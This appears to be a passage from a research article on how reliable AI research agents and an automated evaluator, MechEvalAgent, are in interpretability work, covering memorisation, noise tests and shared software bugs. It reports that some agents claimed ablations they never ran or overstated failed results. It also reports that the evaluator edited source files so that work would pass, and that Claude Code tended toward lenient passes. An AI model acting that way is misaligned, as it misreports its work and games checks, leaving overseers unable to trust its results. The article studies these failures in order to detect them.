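The developers also reviewed the projects themselves, using the same checklist, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. If all 51 were real, there were 138 failures, of which the human reviewers found 63 per cent and MechEvalAgent found 86 per cent. But some of the 51 may be disagreements about the checklist. On duplicated code, MechEvalAgent and the reviewers agreed only 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

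They agreed more than 80 per cent of the time across the whole checklist. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent for evaluators that could read only the written account or could not run the code. This supports running the code as part of a review, but the evidence is limited because only one person reviewed each project and all three reviewers had co-written the paper.

### Claims that the code did not support

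One agent searched for the circuit that chooses "Mary" over "John". It tested its circuit by measuring what percentage of the model's preference for the right name the circuit preserved. The result was −4.2 per cent, so the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name, but the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Rerunning the code could reproduce the −4.2 per cent exactly without correcting the agent's false conclusion.

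By contrast, repeating an experiment on an acronym circuit changed the number but not the conclusion, because the circuit did slightly better on the full dataset. The agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, but it had used only the first 20 examples, without saying so. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used all the examples and got 0.72. The human reviewers missed the discrepancy.

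Besides the agents that claimed ablations they had not run, MechEvalAgent found a human-written repository that lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper. The repository was for a method of erasing concepts from language models. The researchers may well have run those experiments without publishing the code. When a log records every command an agent ran, an experiment's absence from the log is much stronger evidence that it never happened.

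Human reviewers caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, an agent studying multilingual instructions reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 for the whole task, but that figure came only from the translation examples.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files so that it could award a pass, even though its prompt forbade this. The developers then strictly limited file access and used version control to detect changes. They also had a separate agent compare the repeated results with the originals and look for signs that the repeat had relied on outside sources or remembered facts.

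These precautions don't make the repeat fully independent, because the new session uses the same model and could repeat the same misunderstanding. The developers also noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid negative feedback and to give a pass where the checklist was ambiguous. Tan, one of the developers, says they do not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

### Finding an answer or remembering it

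The agent that wrote "strongly supports" may have remembered that researchers had already found a working circuit for this task. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to recall the circuit, it named the original paper and gave the correct layer and head numbers for all the name movers and the heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the giver. It made a few mistakes elsewhere, such as adding extra heads to the group that detects repeated names.

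A reviewer could easily have missed that Claude knew the published answer. During its investigations, Claude never said that it recognised the task, it mostly described the heads in its own words, and its explanations were imperfect.

Claude did not recognise the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but it guessed a similar sequence of steps from one example. An agent can therefore match a published explanation by making a reasonable guess as well as by remembering it.

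To find out whether Claude used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with a randomly shuffled copy:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent receives the real results, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled ones. The researchers tested α = 0 and values from 0.5 to 1. The accuracy of both the agent and the single-pass system barely changed up to α = 0.7 and fell sharply above it.

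The sharp fall shows that Claude wasn't relying on memory alone, but it might still not have found the answer without its memory. Claude may have remembered the circuit and abandoned the memory when the evidence contradicted it.

Accuracy may have held steady at lower noise levels because Claude filled in from memory what it could no longer see, or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise. In the published run, head 9.9 put a weight of 0.87 on "Ryan" in one sentence. The table shows roughly how much of that weight remains after the noise is mixed in, ignoring the much smaller weights on other tokens.

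| Noise level α | Weight left on "Ryan" | Weight on a random token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

At 0.7, a random token has more than twice the weight of "Ryan". But if Haklay and colleagues shuffled each sentence separately, the random token would be in a different position each time, while the recipient would keep a weight of about 0.26 in every sentence. An agent that compared ten sentences could detect this pattern. At 0.9, the pattern would be much weaker. Both readings therefore fit the results.

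Renumbering the heads would help separate what the agent remembers from what it finds by experiment. A transformer adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so swapping two heads in the same layer changes their numbers but not the model's behaviour. If the head now called 9.9 did some other job and the agent still described it as a name mover, the agent would be relying on memory.

An agent with internet access can look up a published answer as well as recall it from training. Searches are easier to check than memory, because a complete log includes each query and the pages it returned, so a reviewer can see whether the agent read the answer before it ran the experiment. Disconnecting the agent from the internet prevents searches but does not remove what the backbone model learned in training.

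### When every run shares the mistake

Fixed experiment APIs make both correct and incorrect results easy to repeat. For example, Haklay and colleagues' agent always gets attention weights without the start marker, so rerunning it would never reveal that a head was inactive.

Runs can share an interpretation as well as a measurement. The documentation for Haklay and colleagues' patching function instructs the agent to conclude that a component stores an identity if patching it raises the probability of the new entity's answer. But patching a head that copies names may barely raise that probability, as with "Anna", so agents following this rule could wrongly conclude in run after run that the head does not carry names.

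*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of why language-model agents fail, documents five bugs in its experimental software, three of which could have led to false conclusions. In one, the code for loading a model left an attention weight unfilled, so the model produced identical activations whatever the context. Any probe or patching experiment on those activations would have given repeatable but meaningless results. A simple check that different prompts give different activations at the last position caught the bug, and the software now runs this check before every probe.

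Another bug in the loading settings caused the software to alter the model's internal values, although the sparse autoencoder had been trained on unaltered ones. The researchers investigated because the autoencoder's reconstruction error was suspiciously high, at 8.65. After they fixed the bug, the error was still 8.58 because the error measure was also faulty, so rerunning the experiment and checking the error would not have shown whether the fix had worked.

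Separately written code can expose such errors, because a second program is unlikely to contain exactly the same bug. But an agent's own code is also more likely to have bugs than a function that people have reviewed. Suppose the shared tool has a chance b of containing a bug that misleads every run, and each run has a chance e of misinterpreting sound results. The chance that all k runs are wrong is

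b + (1 − b)eᵏ.

If each run writes its own code, with a chance c of a misleading bug, the chance that all of them are wrong is

(c + (1 − c)e)ᵏ.

The table uses illustrative values of b = 5 per cent, e = 20 per cent and c = 30 per cent.

| Runs | All wrong with a shared tool | All wrong with separate code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 44% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.6% |

With a shared tool, more runs cannot bring the risk below 5 per cent. Separate code has a much higher risk at first, but its risk is lower than the shared tool's by the fourth run. The formula understates the risk of separate code because it treats the programs' errors as independent. Agents with the same backbone may all omit the start marker, and programs that all use TransformerLens would share any bug in it.

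Agents that can read an experiment's code may also find errors that they could not see without it. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a method for training language models. The released code compared "lns" with "LNS", so the branch containing the paper's method could never run. The agent corrected the mismatch and then reproduced the paper's result. Haklay and colleagues' agent sees only descriptions of its functions, not their code, so it could not find an error like this.

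Researchers could get much of the benefit of both designs by using reviewed functions for most experiments and having someone reimplement the most important result without them. For head 9.9, this would mean writing the patch directly in PyTorch, which TransformerLens is built on, and checking that the probability of "Mary" still falls by 0.14. If the results differ because of a mistake in the shared function, the researchers can correct it once and rerun every logged call. Mistakes in separately written programs take longer to fix, because someone has to find each one.
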